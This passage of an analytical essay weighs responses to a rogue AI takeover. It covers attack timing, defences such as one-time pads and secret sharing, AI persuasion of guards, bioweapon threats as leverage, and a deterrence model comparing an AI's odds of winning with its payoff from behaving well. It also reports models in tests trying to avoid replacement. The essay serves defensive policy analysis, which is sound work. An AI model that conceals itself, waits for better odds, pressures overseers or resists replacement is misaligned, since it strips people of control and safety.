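An open attack shows that the measures are useless only if nearly every rogue AI would wait until they were. As an invented example, suppose four in five would wait that long and one in five would act too soon. If all of them eventually attacked, officials who saw an attack would have a 20% chance that a measure could still work. If people had discovered or retired half of the patient ones before they attacked, the chance would be a third, because impatient systems would make up more of the attackers. Under any mixture of this kind, giving up as soon as an attack began would be a mistake.

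The argument also applies only to attacks whose timing the AI chooses. An engineer might find hidden copies by accident, or an accomplice might confess, while the AI still depended on a few data centers. The measures would be most likely to work then, but officials would find them hardest to justify because the AI might not have hurt anyone yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that none of the five measures would work against a true superintelligence that had prepared for years. Their argument is much weaker for a system that has uneven abilities or is in a hurry, and it gives no reason to think that the first AI to attempt a takeover will be certain to succeed.

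### Defenses that intelligence doesn't remove

Security engineers can defend a system against a cleverer opponent by relying on limits that cleverness doesn't change. Edward Geist and his RAND colleague Moon looked for such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a working paper that Gruetzemacher uses as part of the basis for his own proposals. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also build on that paper in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), drawing on limits on computation, on what anyone can learn from a given amount of information, and on manipulating the physical world.

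In one example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers that only Alice and Bob hold.

To send a six-letter word, Alice shifts each letter along the alphabet by the next number on the list, and neither of them ever uses those numbers again. Every six-letter word fits the result equally well, so no amount of intelligence would let AIvan tell from the message whether Alice wrote "ATTACK" or "DEFEND".

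Random lists could also protect the measures themselves. A substation worker who receives a shutdown order by phone could demand a ten-digit code from a sealed list and cross it off after use. An AI that imitated a minister's voice perfectly would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of guessing the code.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater also suggest splitting secrets among several people. For example, the secret can be the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the secret. One point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. With more complicated curves, it can take three people, or ten, to find the secret. Governments could divide the key for licensing AI chips this way, so that an AI would gain nothing by persuading only one holder.

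Vermeer and Heitzenrater present all this as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect defense. They expect good safeguards to force an AI to use more time, computing power and energy, and to make detection more likely. That could still greatly weaken the argument from concealment, because an AI that has to take more risks is less able to wait safely.

### Where hardening could fail

Securing computer systems only after an AI becomes dangerous would probably be too late, because replacing insecure equipment takes years. In 2016, American officials began a competition for encryption that quantum computers can't break. The government set 2035 as its target for most of the switch in 2022, and the first standards were published in 2024. By comparison, Anthropic's models took only nine months to become far better at copying a model onto another machine.

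People also misuse sound methods, and human opponents have exploited the mistakes. During the Second World War the Soviet Union printed some of its one-time pads twice, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. In 2008 a USB drive carried a spying program into the US military's classified networks, which are separate from the public internet, and staff took about 14 months to remove it.

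Even if the switches were perfectly protected, an AI could stop people from using them in other ways, such as threatening to release a disease if anyone cut its power. To address this, Gruetzemacher proposes monitoring the equipment for making biological weapons, along with other technologies that appear in takeover scenarios. But this monitoring could miss weapons that nobody has invented yet.

Defenses that depend on people are the hardest to assess. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five text conversations with volunteers who had to decide whether to release it, and three of them released it. He never published the conversations, and five are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a single guard is not enough to keep an AI confined.

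Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that requiring several people makes it harder. Suppose an AI could persuade any one person 30% of the time. It would persuade all three people needed for a switch only 2.7% of the time, if they decided independently. If it tried 100 such switches, it would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one, but people would also refuse it about 210 times. If each refusal had only a 1% chance of leading to a report that someone took seriously, the AI would have an 88% chance of being exposed.

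Three colleagues who have the same boss or have seen the same faked video won't decide independently, so the 2.7% is too optimistic. Requiring more people helps most where an AI needs many of them in different places, because any of them could raise the alarm, and helps less where one successful deception is enough.

### Making a takeover less attractive

Gruetzemacher claims that hardening can make recovery from some losses of control "extremely costly" rather than "impossible". He wants experts to list every situation in which people could not regain control, then find protections that would make recovery possible, starting with the easiest. They should aim to remove attacks that are sure to work, so that an AI has only uncertain ones left. He insists that they design for a hostile AI, because protections that work against human attackers may fail against it.

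This could make some takeovers recoverable, though the list would never be complete. Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organization could manage a task this large, and concedes that many protections may achieve little unless most of the world adopts them.

He also expects resilience to deter an AI, partly by making a takeover harder to plan. A simple model shows when this could work. Let *w* be the AI's chance of winning, and let *s* be the share of its goals that it expects to achieve by behaving well. If a successful takeover would achieve all its goals and a failed one none of them, the AI should attempt a takeover only if

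**w > s**

If *s* is 30% and hardening reduces *w* from 50% to 20%, the AI is better off behaving. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it may have an *s* of 2%, so a 20% chance of winning would still look attractive. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the systems with the most reason to act early, although hardening would still reduce their chance of success.

Developers could also raise *s*. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, partly because some models had tried to avoid replacement in tests. Nobody knows whether this would reassure a real rogue AI, since stored weights achieve nothing unless someone runs them. A patient AI could also respond to deterrence by waiting for better odds. The delay would help people only if they improved their defenses faster than the AI improved its plan.

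### Prevention and preparation

Vermeer puts prevention first because the available measures are so weak. Gruetzemacher concludes that response and resilience need their own investment, and considers them politically easier than slowing AI development and more certain than solving alignment. Vermeer also wants coordination before a crisis and urgent research on further options, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

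The risk of catastrophe is the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance that the response then fails. With invented figures of 10% and 90%, the risk is 9%. Halving the chance of losing control reduces the risk to 4.5%, while lowering the chance of a failed response to 80% reduces it only to 8%. Doing both reduces it to 4%. On these figures prevention deserves more money, but someone who thought prevention politically hopeless could reasonably spend the next dollar on the response.

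Gruetzemacher's claim that resilience is politically easy needs more evidence. By his own account, no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Nvidia opposes off switches in its chips, and Congress has not passed a kill-switch law.

Confidence in a response could also weaken prevention. Companies might take more risks if they believed that governments could stop a rogue AI. If this raised the chance of a loss of control from 10% to 12%, the total risk would be 9.6% even with the better response, which is worse than doing nothing. Governments could reduce this danger by telling the public how unreliable the measures are.

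Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than Vermeer and want governments to halt the development of frontier AI. Yudkowsky had little faith in technical prevention. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that in a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, Yudkowsky declared that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard". If only a halt can work, planning for a rogue superintelligence is wasted effort. Planning could still help against a weaker system, and a government that supports a halt also needs a plan in case another country breaks it.

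Others now treat preparation as a subject in its own right. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026) has a section on incident response and resilience, separate from its chapter on controlling AI systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also calls for resilience at the core of national AI strategy.

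Some work helps both to prevent a loss of control and to respond to one. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile AI before the response has to disrupt infrastructure, and he wants each developer to write an incident plan. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse such plans regularly and that governments protect employees who report dangers. Good monitoring inside a company can prevent an escape, and if an AI escapes anyway, the records can help investigators trace its copies. A measure such as a $15 billion grain reserve competes more directly with prevention for money. It would not prevent a loss of control, though it could also feed people after a severe solar storm or a nuclear war.
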